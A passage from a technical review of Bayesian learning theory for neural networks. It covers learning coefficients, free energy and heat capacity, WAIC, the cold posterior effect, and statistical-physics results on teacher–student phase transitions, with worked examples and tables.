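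The last row also shows that the formula can be used far outside its range of validity. At n = 10,000, λ log n is 332 and (m − 1) log log n is 1,634, and subtracting the second from the first gives a complexity of about −1,300. The complexity cannot be negative on average, because expected F is never lower than nS. The remainder, which stays bounded as n grows, must therefore be very large here to offset the negative value.

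According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), deep linear networks are the most realistic setting with theoretical values of λ. They are therefore used to test sampling methods for estimating λ, and Furman and Lau report that the estimates agree with the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights.

### Upper bounds for nonlinear networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe give an upper bound on λ for deep ReLU networks. They assume that the inputs are bounded, that a ReLU network generated the data with Gaussian noise, and that the learning network is at least as deep and as wide as that one. Then λ is at most half the number of weights and biases in the network that generated the data. If that network has 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and 1 output, it has 241 weights and biases, so λ is at most 120.5, even if the learning network has a million. At n = 10,000 the law then gives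 a generalisation error of at most about 0.012, provided that the error has an expansion of this form.

The proof counts only the part of the posterior near one family of exact solutions, so it can overestimate F but never underestimate it. In these solutions, some units copy the true network, the spare units are always off, and the spare layers pass their signals through with a positive bias so that the ReLU never sets them to zero. Most of the spare weights can vary freely within this family, so they add nothing to λ.

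The spare weights can still add a great deal to the constant. Many of them must have a particular sign, and each such condition holds with probability one half under a symmetric prior, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the bound on F. A million conditions would add 693,000, while the λ term at 10,000 examples is 1,110. This constant counts towards the area under the learning curve, so the theorem allows very large errors early on. The true constant may be much lower, because the network has many other solutions, but the theorem does not establish this.

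Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, study convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters over them. They compare networks with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to the output of a later layer. With skip connections, λ is again at most half the parameter count of the network that generated the data. Without them, each spare convolutional layer has to copy its input, which restricts its weights and increases the bound.

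The test of this law used 4 × 4 images in two classes. A small trained network generated the labels, and larger networks learned from them by Langevin sampling, which follows the slope of the loss with added noise. If the law holds, n times the test error should be at most the bound on λ.

| Convolutional network | n × test error (standard error) | Bound on λ | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
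| One more layer, no skip | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| Two more layers, no skip | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| One more layer, with skip | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| Two more layers, with skip | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All five results are well below d/2, and the errors of the networks with skip connections barely depend on depth, as predicted. But three of the five exceed the bound, one of them by more than three standard errors. Nagayasu and Watanabe suspect that the sampler had not converged. If so, the experiment supports the general pattern but is not a precise test of the law.

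More detailed results exist for networks with one hidden layer, which this literature calls three-layer networks. Aoyagi extends the exact formula to ReLU units by dividing the input space into regions where the network is linear. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives an upper bound for smooth activation functions such as swish and explains it as a shopping problem. The spare units' incoming weights set the budget, their outgoing weights set the number of items wanted, and the powers in the activation function's Taylor series are the prices. The number of items the budget can buy, fractions included, is the most that the spare units can add to 2λ.

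Consider a network of ten swish units with one input, one output and no biases, where the true function is zero. Kurumadani's bound on λ is half the number of terms of the sequence 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on that fit, in order, into a total of 10, counting fractions. The first three terms add up to 7, and the remaining 3 is half of the fourth, so 3.5 terms fit. λ is therefore at most 1.75, whereas half the parameter count is 10. The bound matches values known from earlier work when there is one input, but it can be too high when there are more.

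### Is this what practitioners mean by generalisation?

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that these results do not explain why networks generalise. In his view, they describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good performance, whereas the puzzle is why networks do well with little data for their size. He calls the λ/n law "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good predictions only relative to the prior implicit in the network. But the classical guarantee is weaker than his argument suggests, because it depends on the capacity of the whole class of functions, while λ depends on the true function and is smaller when that function needs fewer units.

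Skalse mainly argues that a low λ need not mean a simple function. The example is a polynomial whose constant term is one weight, whose coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. Skalse states that x⁴ has the lowest λ, but Aoyagi's results suggest that x⁴ and the constant function 1 both have λ = 5/2, because each coefficient contributes ½ whether or not it is zero. The constant has the higher multiplicity, 11 against 7. Skalse's general point still holds in a simpler model. If the prediction is (1 + w³)x⁴, the function x⁴ has λ = 1/6 and the zero function has λ = 1/2, so the more complicated function has the lower λ.

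Daniel Murfet accepted the general point in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet distinguished between how models with so many weights can generalise at all and why neural networks do so on natural data. In Murfet's view, the theory comes close to explaining the "how", subject to doubts about the large-n limit, the variance condition and the gap between the posterior and SGD. It is far from explaining the "why", which would require showing why λ is low for real networks and real data. Skalse agreed with this division. Patrick Forré, of the University of Amsterdam, commented that practitioners usually train a single network with SGD, plot a different kind of error and care about finite samples, so the theory answers a different question from theirs.

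In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the formula is correct for large enough n but argues that the required n could be exponential in the number of weights. A small change to K can also change λ. If K = w⁴, then λ is 1/4, but adding 0.001w² raises it to 1/2, because the w² term dominates close to the minimum. Until n reaches about a million, though, F still grows as though λ were 1/4. The same thing happens when a linear network learns a matrix that is only approximately of low rank. For matrices whose singular values (the strengths of their independent directions) fall off gradually, as they do in trained networks, Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth of F with n.

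Murfet regards the free energy formula's range of validity as an empirical question. In the experiments Murfet cites, the formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small n, but it is still unknown whether it remains useful for large language models.

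## What do temperature and heat capacity measure in a network?

Multiplying the training loss by an inverse temperature β turns the free energy into a function:

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−β nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

At β = 0 the data have no influence, and F(0) = 0 because the prior integrates to one. F(1) is the ordinary free energy. The tempered posterior, the matching distribution over weights, is proportional to exp(−β nLₙ(w)) φ(w). As β rises from 0 to 1, it changes from the prior into the ordinary posterior, and beyond 1 it narrows further around the weights that fit the data best.

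### The derivatives of F(β)

Differentiating the logarithm brings a factor of nLₙ(w) down into the integral and divides by the integral itself, which makes an average. Write E_β and Var_β for the mean and variance under the tempered posterior. Then

F′(β) = E_β[nLₙ(w)]

F″(β) = −Var_β[nLₙ(w)]

The first derivative is the average of the total training loss, and the second is minus the variance of that total. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, derives the second result from a more general rule that the average of any quantity changes with β at a rate equal to its covariance with the log likelihood. These identities hold for both singular and regular models.

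In the flexible coin model with 7 heads in 10 flips, the average total loss is 10 under the prior (β = 0) and 6.55 at β = 1, and it approaches the best fit's loss of 6.11 as β grows. If the average loss is plotted against β, the area under the curve from β = 0 to β = 1 is F, which is 7.19 here. Thermodynamic integration estimates F for larger models by estimating this area. At β = 1 the variance of the total loss is 0.39.

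In physics, heat capacity is the rate at which a system's average energy rises with its temperature. With T = 1/β, the same definition gives

C(β) = β² Var_β[nLₙ(w)]

### Why heat capacity counts weights

Suppose that the total loss is exactly quadratic around its minimum,

nLₙ(w) = E₀ + ½ Σ hⱼ(wⱼ − ŵⱼ)²

with d positive curvatures hⱼ and a prior that is nearly flat in this region. The tempered posterior is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(βhⱼ) for weight j. Each term of the sum equals 1/(2β) times the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so its mean is 1/(2β) and its variance is 1/(2β²). Adding up the d terms gives

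average total loss = E₀ + d/(2β)

variance of total loss = d/(2β²)

C = d/2

The curvatures cancel, so steep and shallow directions each contribute ½. LaMont and Wiggins identify this with the equipartition theorem of physics, under which every such degree of freedom has the same thermal energy. A completely flat direction contributes nothing.

With a Gaussian prior, each weight can contribute any amount between 0 and ½ to the heat capacity. If the prior is centred on ŵ and has precision α (one over its variance), weight j contributes ½[βhⱼ/(βhⱼ + α)]². At β = 1, this is 0.41 if the data constrain the weight ten times as strongly as the prior does, 0.125 if they constrain it equally, and 0.004 if the prior constrains it ten times as strongly as the data do. In this sense, heat capacity is an effective number of parameters divided by two.

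For a singular model, the learning coefficient λ takes the place of d/2. By the volume law with m = 1, the amount of weight space at excess loss ε per example is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting it by exp(−βnε) produces a gamma distribution for the total excess loss, with mean λ/β and variance λ/β², so C = λ. This calculation leaves out the noise in the training data. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) includes a random term for it, which is smaller than λ/β by a factor of order √β. Imai therefore estimates λ from the variance at a small β proportional to 1/log n. As *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) points out, adding a constant to the loss leaves the variance unchanged, so this method does not need the loss at the minimum, unlike methods based on the average loss.

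### Sample size as inverse temperature

In LaMont and Wiggins's convention, where the sample size n is the inverse temperature, the first derivative of F becomes its expected rise from one more example. Call this rise U(n), the expected loss of the Bayes forecast. The counterpart of heat capacity, which they name the learning capacity, is

C(n) = −n² dU/dn

In a regular model U is about L* + d/(2n), so the learning capacity is d/2, and in a singular model it is λ.

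The two capacities thus have the same large-n value in these cases, but one comes from varying β and the other from varying n. Raising β gives more weight to the same examples, so the first derivative of the free energy with respect to β is a training loss. The first derivative with respect to n is a test loss because raising n adds new examples. In a regular model that contains the truth, networks drawn from the posterior have an average training loss of about S per example, whereas the Bayes forecast has a test loss of about S + d/(2n).

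With little data the learning capacity can be far below d/2. LaMont and Wiggins calculate it for K unknown means with a Gaussian prior that is worth N₀ observations:

C = (K/2) / (1 + N₀/n)²

When n equals N₀, the capacity is a quarter of its final value. Another of their examples, a mixture of two exponential decays, has three free parameters. With 100 observations, the capacity is 1.5, half the number of parameters, if both components are present. If the data come from only one component, it drops to 0.61 because the other component's rate has no effect on the predictions. Physicists call a similar loss of active degrees of freedom "freeze-out", and LaMont and Wiggins speculate that it explains why many high-dimensional models predict so well.

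### The learning capacity of trained networks

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, tested the idea on real networks. For each of about 15 sample sizes, they drew four data sets with replacement, split each into five folds and trained five networks per fold from different random starts. They estimated U(n) as the average held-out loss of these 100 networks. Taking differences between neighbouring points would have amplified the noise, so they assumed that the capacity follows an S-shaped curve in log n, integrated that curve to get U(n), and fitted the result to the measured losses.

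The table gives their results at the largest sample sizes, which were 50,000 for the image data sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and 2 million for the text data set WikiText-2.

| Data set | Network | Weights | Learning capacity | Capacity as share of weights | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% | 0.09 |
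| MNIST | LeNet | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | AllCNN | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% | 0.43 |
| WikiText-2 | RNN | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% | 5.53 |
| WikiText-2 | LSTM | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% | 4.86 |

The heat capacity is below 2% of the number of weights in every network, although the uncertainties for MNIST are nearly as large as the estimates. The capacity is higher for harder tasks. On synthetic data, the same fully connected network had a capacity of 1,117 when the inputs varied in many directions and 70 when they varied in few.

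The evidence that a lower capacity means a lower test loss is weaker. Chen and colleagues ranked networks by capacity and by test loss at fixed sample size, and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for CIFAR-10 and −0.03 for WikiText-2. They describe the first two as good correlations, but in their table the network with the larger capacity had the lower test loss at the largest sample size on both CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2.

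This can happen because heat capacity measures how much a network's loss can still fall with more data, not the level it will reach. By the definition of C, if it stays constant from some n onwards, then U(n) = U(∞) + C/n. C/n is 0.12 for the Wide-ResNet and 0.09 for AllCNN, so on that assumption their losses with unlimited data would be about 0.31 and 0.44. This difference is larger than the difference in C/n, so it determines which network has the lower loss.

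Chen and colleagues also plotted test loss against capacity for fully connected networks with 10 to 100 hidden units. They found no double descent. The loss rose with capacity except at 50,000 examples, where the slope was not statistically significant. They had shown double descent in the number of weights at that sample size, so a clear upward trend there would have been more informative than the absence of a second descent.

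Two features of the method limit what we can infer from it about free energy. The networks were trained in the ordinary way rather than sampled from a posterior, so U(n) is the average test loss of single networks and its integral need not equal F. The estimate is also computed from a measured learning curve, so it requires held-out data, which computing F does not.

### Singular fluctuation and WAIC

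Watanabe's singular learning theory has another measure of complexity, which estimates test loss from the training data. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, starts from the functional variance. For each training example one takes the variance of its log probability over the posterior, and then adds up these variances:

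V = Σ Var_w[log p(xᵢ|w)]

At β = 1 and in the limit of large n, the singular fluctuation ν is half the average of V over training sets. A regular model that contains the true distribution has ν = λ = d/2, but in a singular model ν and λ generally differ.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) at β = 1 is

WAIC = (training loss per example of the posterior-averaged forecast) + V/n

On average over training sets, WAIC equals the expected loss of that forecast on a new example, apart from an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. This also holds for singular models if they meet the variance condition from the free energy formula. The average gap between test and training loss is therefore about 2ν/n. Because WAIC estimates only the loss on the next example, it can rank two models differently from F, as in the catch-up phenomenon.

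For the flexible coin model after 7 heads in 10 flips, the training loss of the averaged forecast is 0.613 per flip and V/n is 0.091, so WAIC is 0.705, while leave-one-out cross-validation gives 0.706. Watanabe proves that the two agree in general for large n, for each training set and not only on average. The real expected loss on the next flip is 0.613 if the coin's bias is 0.7 and 0.752 if the coin is fair.

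Watanabe also proves that the Bayes generalisation error and the cross-validation error, both measured relative to the best weights, add up to about 2λ/n whatever the training set. When one is above its average, the other is therefore below it. So although WAIC is reliable on average, a training set that makes a model's WAIC unusually low, relative to the loss of its best weights, tends to give the model an unusually high test error.

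Most evidence for WAIC comes from small models. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, showed that V still characterises the generalisation gap in overparameterised settings, which the conventional theory does not cover. They estimated V by Langevin sampling in linear regressions and neural networks with more than a thousand weights.

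### Is singular fluctuation a specific heat?

Plummer (December 2025) proposed in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models* that singular fluctuation is exactly a specific heat, obtained from the second derivative of F. But F″ contains the variance of the total loss, while V is a sum of per-example variances, and the two differ in the coin example.

| Data | Variance of total loss | Sum of per-flip variances, V |
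|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Making heads more probable lowers the loss on every head and raises it on every tail, so the changes largely cancel in the total loss. The negative covariances between head and tail losses account for this cancellation in the variance of the total, but V leaves out all covariances. With more data, the variance of the total tends to ½ per weight and V tends to 1 per weight.

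The proof in Plummer's 2025 paper sets the variance of the total equal to the sum of the variances, which would be correct only if the covariances cancelled. The lemma then has V/2 on the right-hand side, and the paper attributes the ½ to normalisation. V/2 does approach the heat capacity in a regular model that contains the truth, such as the coin model, but this is a coincidence of that case. Suppose instead that a model estimates an unknown mean and assumes a noise variance of 1 when the real noise variance is 4. With a flat prior and plenty of data, the variance of the total loss is still ½ because the loss is exactly quadratic, so the heat capacity is ½. But V is about 4, which makes V/2 about 2.

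The paper also reports as an empirical result that the complexity term in WAIC is twice the specific heat at β = 1, but this follows from defining the specific heat as V/2. In the paper's experiments on regression with low-rank matrices, both the estimated ν and the posterior variance of the matrix's effective rank fell as β rose. This supports the looser interpretation of ν as a measure of how much the posterior's predictions fluctuate, but not the identity with F″.

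### The cold posterior effect

So far β has been a device for defining derivatives at or below β = 1. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that networks often predict better at much larger values. They sampled weights in proportion to

[p(D|w) φ(w)]^(1/T)

and averaged the forecasts. T = 1 is the ordinary posterior, and T below 1 gives a "cold" one. This version raises the prior to the power 1/T as well, which multiplies the variance of a Gaussian prior by T, whereas F(β) leaves the prior alone. The data count 1/T times in both.

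ResNet-20, an image network with 20 layers, had markedly better accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10 once T was below 1/10. Even at T = 0.0001, which counts every image 10,000 times, the averaged prediction was better than that of a single network trained with SGD, which in turn did better than the ordinary posterior at T = 1. A network that classified IMDB film reviews did best with T between about 0.01 and 0.2.

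Wenzel and colleagues first looked for a fault in their sampler. When they generated data from the prior of a small network, T = 1 gave the best predictions, as theory requires, and their method agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact sampler that needs much more computation. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect in the larger networks. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a typical ResNet-20 drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. But no choice of prior variance removed the effect, and in a separate experiment the best temperature fell as networks became larger.

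### Rival explanations

One proposed explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation. Image networks usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, which the formula for the posterior does not account for. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, obtained near-optimal performance without cooling and concluded that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. Augmentation does not explain the IMDB result, which was obtained without it. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, also cite work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted when the model treated augmentation in a principled way.

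The labels in standard image collections contain few mistakes because people have checked and filtered them. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) shows that common priors imply far more randomness in the labels than this, and that cooling usually reduces this assumed randomness. In regression with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks, every tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a modified prior, so cooling is a way of correcting the model. According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, modelling label noise correctly removes part of the benefit of cooling but not all of it.

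The same review reports that weight priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian reduce the effect. This evidence comes mainly from sampling methods.

*Approximate posteriors.* Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, found a cold posterior effect in linear regression with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no data augmentation. The cause was mean-field variational inference, a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. For example, a model might have two weights with prior variance 1, and ten training examples in which both inputs equal 1 and the noise variance is 1. These data determine the sum of the weights well but give no information about their difference. For a new example with both inputs equal to 1, the variance of the prediction is 0.095 under the exact posterior and 0.18 under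 the mean-field approximation. Cooling to T ≈ 0.52 corrects this. For inputs of 1 and −1, the approximation instead underestimates the variance, giving 0.18 when the exact value is 2, so a warmer posterior would be better.

In November 2026 Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximate methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ on three image data sets, without augmentation. The effect was pronounced for mean-field methods, mixed for the Laplace approximation and weak for most methods that train a group of interacting networks. These results show that the size of the effect depends strongly on the approximation method, and that a cold optimum found with one method is poor evidence about the exact posterior. Changing the family of prior made little difference, but they kept the priors' settings fixed and tried only simple families, so the experiment does not rule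 out the prior as a cause. The other causes remain plausible in the settings where researchers found them, and no single explanation covers every case.

### What this means for F at β = 1

A posterior colder than β = 1 may predict much better, which is known as the cold posterior effect. This effect is consistent with the link between F and the Bayes generalisation error, which holds however well the exact β = 1 posterior predicts. But F is the integral of the average training loss from β = 0 to β = 1, so it contains no direct information about colder posteriors. If two architectures benefit from cooling by different amounts, F may rank them correctly at β = 1 but wrongly at the temperatures where they perform best.

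Temperature can affect a model's error even when the sample is large. *Priors Matter* (2025), which reports better performance at lower temperatures in Bayesian reinforcement learning, cites a proof that tempering stops affecting predictions under several conditions, including a large sample. But Watanabe limits this independence to regular models and states that in singular models the large-n error depends strongly on β.

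Replacing F with F(β) at the best-performing β creates two problems. When β is not 1, exp(−F(β)) is generally not a normalised probability of the data, and the rise in F(β) from one example to the next is no longer the log loss of a forecast, so the argument from the product rule fails. Choosing β by its performance on a validation set also loses F's advantage of needing no held-out data. The Gaussian process result suggests that, where possible, it is better to change the prior or the noise model until β = 1 predicts well, and then calculate F for the corrected model.

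## Where free energy can be calculated exactly, does it give the right test error?

Since around 1990 physicists have studied this question in models where one network, the teacher, labels random inputs and another, the student, learns from the labelled examples. The test error is how often the student disagrees with the teacher on new inputs. For large networks of this kind, theorists can often calculate both F and the test error. F gives the right error for networks drawn from the posterior, but it can give the wrong error for a trained network, because training may get stuck among weights whose free energy is not the lowest.

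### From free energy to test error

The simplest student is a perceptron, a network with no hidden units. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, works through the case in which the teacher is a perceptron too. The inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and both weight vectors have squared length d. The overlap R is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 if the student matches the teacher and 0 if the vectors are perpendicular. The test error is

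ε(R) = arccos(R)/π

because each perceptron divides the inputs with a plane, and the two disagree only on inputs that fall between the planes. An overlap of 0 gives an error of 0.5, and an overlap of 0.98 still gives 0.064.

All weight settings with the same R have the same test error, so one can group them by R and calculate each group's free energy as energy minus entropy. Both terms grow in proportion to d, so in a large network nearly all the posterior probability lies at the R with the lowest free energy. The value of ε(R) at that minimum is the test error of a typical network drawn from the posterior. Alternatively, one can differentiate the average F, which by the difference formula gives the expected log loss of the Bayes forecast.

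### The replica method

F also depends on the particular training set, so theorists average it over random training sets. In a large network the average describes almost any single set as well. The average of log Z is hard to calculate, but averages of whole-number powers of Z are often manageable. The replica method connects them through the identity

E[log Z] = lim (1/s) log E[Zˢ] as s → 0

For a whole number s, Zˢ is the partition function of s copies of the student, all learning from the same examples. Its average over the examples depends only on the copies' overlaps with one another and with the teacher. The method is to calculate this average for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, assume that the resulting formula also holds for fractions, and let s shrink to zero.

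The identity is correct, but the calculation that uses it is not a proof. A function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between. The calculation also takes the network size to infinity before taking s to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order. Most calculations also assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies has the same overlap.

*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proves the final formula for a family of one-layer models that includes the perceptron with binary weights, provided that the student uses the correct prior and noise model. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, derives rigorous bounds from the physicists' ideas. These bounds can be much tighter than those of classical learning theory and can show sudden transitions.

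### The perceptron with binary weights

*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) gives the classic example. Every weight of the teacher and the student is +1 or −1, and the training loss is the number of wrong labels. When the inverse temperature β is close to zero, each example has very little influence, so learning requires a number of examples n proportional to d/β, where d is the number of weights. With so many examples, training error and test error become equal, and averaging Z before taking the logarithm gives the exact answer without the replica method. The only remaining parameter is a = βn/d, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature.

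Counting errors in this way is equivalent to assuming that each label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^β). At high temperature the student therefore treats the labels as almost random, even though the teacher's labels are all correct.

A student with overlap R has a share (1 + R)/2 of its weights in common with the teacher. Counting the ways to choose those weights gives the entropy per weight:

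s(R) = −((1 + R)/2) log((1 + R)/2) − ((1 − R)/2) log((1 − R)/2)

The free energy per weight, apart from a constant log 2 from the uniform prior, is then

g(R) = a·arccos(R)/π − s(R)

Without data, g is lowest at R = 0, where the entropy is log 2. At R = 1 the student makes no errors and only one of the 2^d settings has this overlap, so g is 0 for every a. Once g is positive at all other overlaps, R = 1 becomes the minimum and the student generalises perfectly.

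Setting the slope of g to zero gives a = π√(1 − R²) artanh(R). The smaller solution for R is a minimum at which the student generalises poorly.

| a | R at the poor minimum | Test error there | g there | Lower minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.24 | Poor |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.06 | Poor |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.03 | Perfect |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.08 | Perfect |

At a ≈ 1.7 the two minima are equally deep, and the posterior's test error drops from 0.30 to zero. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, like water freezing.

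The error cannot approach zero gradually because near-perfect students have a higher free energy than the perfect one. A student with 1% of its weights wrong mislabels 6.4% of inputs, while the entropy of such students is only 0.056 per weight. Even at a = 1, the errors raise the free energy more than the entropy lowers it, so R = 1 is already a local minimum. If the weights can take any real value, the entropy is ½ log(1 − R²) plus a constant, which falls without limit as R approaches 1. The free energy then has a single minimum, at R = a/√(a² + π²), and the error declines smoothly, roughly as 1/a once a is large. At a = 2.1 the error is still 0.31.

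In this example, the derivative of g's minimum with respect to a is the test error, so the area under the error curve up to the transition is exactly log 2 per weight, which is the free energy of picking one setting of the weights out of 2^d. After the transition, the posterior makes no more errors and F stops rising.

### The metastable state

The poor minimum persists past the transition. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, reports that it disappears at a = 2.08. Between a = 1.7 and 2.08 it is metastable, meaning it is a minimum but not the lowest one.

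A training method that changes a few weights at a time has to pass through the overlaps in between, where g is higher. At a = 1.8, this barrier peaks at R = 0.95, where g is 0.034 higher than at the poor minimum. In a student with 1,000 weights, the total difference is about 34, so overlaps at the peak are roughly 10¹⁵ times less probable than those at the poor minimum. A larger student is even less likely to cross the barrier and can remain at an error of 0.28 although the posterior's error is zero.

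If the student never crosses the barrier, its error falls slowly to 0.19 at a = 2.08 and only then drops to zero. The global free energy therefore gives the wrong test error for this student over a range of training-set sizes, while the local free energy, restricted to overlaps around the poor minimum, gives the right one.

Biehl reports that Monte Carlo simulations of training show the corresponding hysteresis, in which the result depends on whether a is rising or falling. Kinzel cites a replica calculation that shows a similar transition at zero temperature, so the effect is not confined to high temperature. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, had already found that perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable state for intermediate numbers of examples. They identified this state as a spin glass, a disordered system with many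 separate minima.

### Sudden drops in networks with hidden units

The test error can also drop suddenly with continuous weights. Schwarze and Hertz used the replica method to analyse a committee machine, a network whose output is the majority vote of its hidden units, with many hidden units. When the number of examples was proportional to the number of inputs, the test error levelled off above zero. When the number of examples was proportional to the much larger number of weights, the error dropped discontinuously for both binary and continuous weights.

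Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, collect further examples and argue that nearly any non-trivial model behaves like this in the appropriate limit. They apply the idea to deep networks that fit randomly changed labels. In their account, wrong labels reduce the effective amount of data per weight, which can push a network across a transition to a phase where it still fits the training set but does badly on new data. Stopping training early, they argue, raises an effective temperature and can return the network to the phase where it generalises. The analogy is qualitative, because they do not derive this temperature from the training procedure. Huang and Deng are more cautious about such transitions and note that whether hidden units specialise abruptly depends on the model.

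### Wide networks with one or more hidden layers

Until recently, theorists could solve networks with hidden layers only by keeping the number of hidden units small, making all the activations linear, or making the layers so wide that the network becomes a Gaussian process and its hidden units barely adapt to the task. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) removed these restrictions. In its model, the width of each hidden layer is proportional to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples is proportional to d², and so to the number of weights. The teacher has random weights, and its outputs include Gaussian noise. The student has the same architecture and is given the distribution of the teacher's weights and the noise level, but not the weights themselves.

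Several overlaps now take the place of R. One measures how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the teacher's function, and others measure how closely its hidden units match the teacher's. The values that minimise F determine K*, the covariance between the outputs of two networks drawn independently from the posterior and given the same new input. If K₀ is the variance of one such output and Δ the noise variance, the mean squared test error of the posterior-averaged prediction is

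Δ + K₀ − K*

This works because, when the student's prior is correct, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from another draw from the posterior. So the more closely two draws agree with each other, the more closely they agree with the teacher.

With one hidden layer, the theory predicts two phases. When data are scarce, the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function perfectly and approximates the quadratic part, without identifying any individual hidden unit. The rest of the function acts like extra noise. Above a critical amount of data, the student specialises, meaning its hidden units start to align one by one with the teacher's. Units with a strong effect on the output specialise first. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports the same order for a single hidden layer. If all units have equally strong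 effects, they specialise together. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input need the least data, and deeper teachers are harder to learn.

The derivation uses the replica method, which is unproved, and also assumes without proof that the outputs of the teacher and of the posterior draws on a new input are jointly Gaussian. Barbier and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption in a network with 300 inputs and 150 hidden units, and found that the joint distribution's moment generating function differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average. The theory covers most activation functions for one hidden layer, but with three or more hidden layers it requires an activation function with no linear or quadratic component, which excludes the usual ones.

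The predicted test errors agree closely with simulations. One comparison used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to train networks with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, with both ReLU and tanh activations. The sampler started close to the teacher's weights, so the agreement confirms the calculation of the posterior's error but does not show that a sampler could find these weights from a random start.

### Cases where training misses the optimum

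Barbier and colleagues also tested ordinary starting points, using two Monte Carlo samplers, the optimiser ADAM (a common variant of SGD) and a message-passing algorithm. The outcome depended on the teacher. When its output weights could take only a few discrete values, the algorithms failed to specialise and stayed with the quadratic approximation. They argue that, for many teachers, the time to specialise grows exponentially with d. As in the binary perceptron, other solutions of the same equations predict the errors of the stuck networks, exactly for most of the algorithms and fairly accurately for ADAM.

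Gradient training may also need more data than the posterior does. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) follows the overlap between one student unit and one teacher unit during training and estimates when this overlap becomes large. The number of examples needed for training grows as the width to a power r greater than 2, whereas the posterior specialises with a number proportional to the width squared. For r = 3 and a width of 1,000, training needs 1,000 times as many examples, ignoring constant factors.

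The best architecture can also differ between Bayesian and trained students. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) compares the posterior's error with that of students trained with ADAM. With two examples per weight, an ADAM-trained student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. No Bayesian student can do better on average than one that matches the teacher, so the narrow student's advantage comes from the training method.

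### Do the best evidence and the best test error coincide?

A student whose architecture, prior and noise level all match the teacher's has both the lowest free energy F and the lowest log loss on the next example, averaged over teachers drawn from the prior and over their data sets. Any other student's F exceeds the matched student's on average by a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The matched student has the lowest average log loss because it predicts with the correct probabilities. This agreement between F and test loss follows from the set-up, so mismatched students are a harder test of F.

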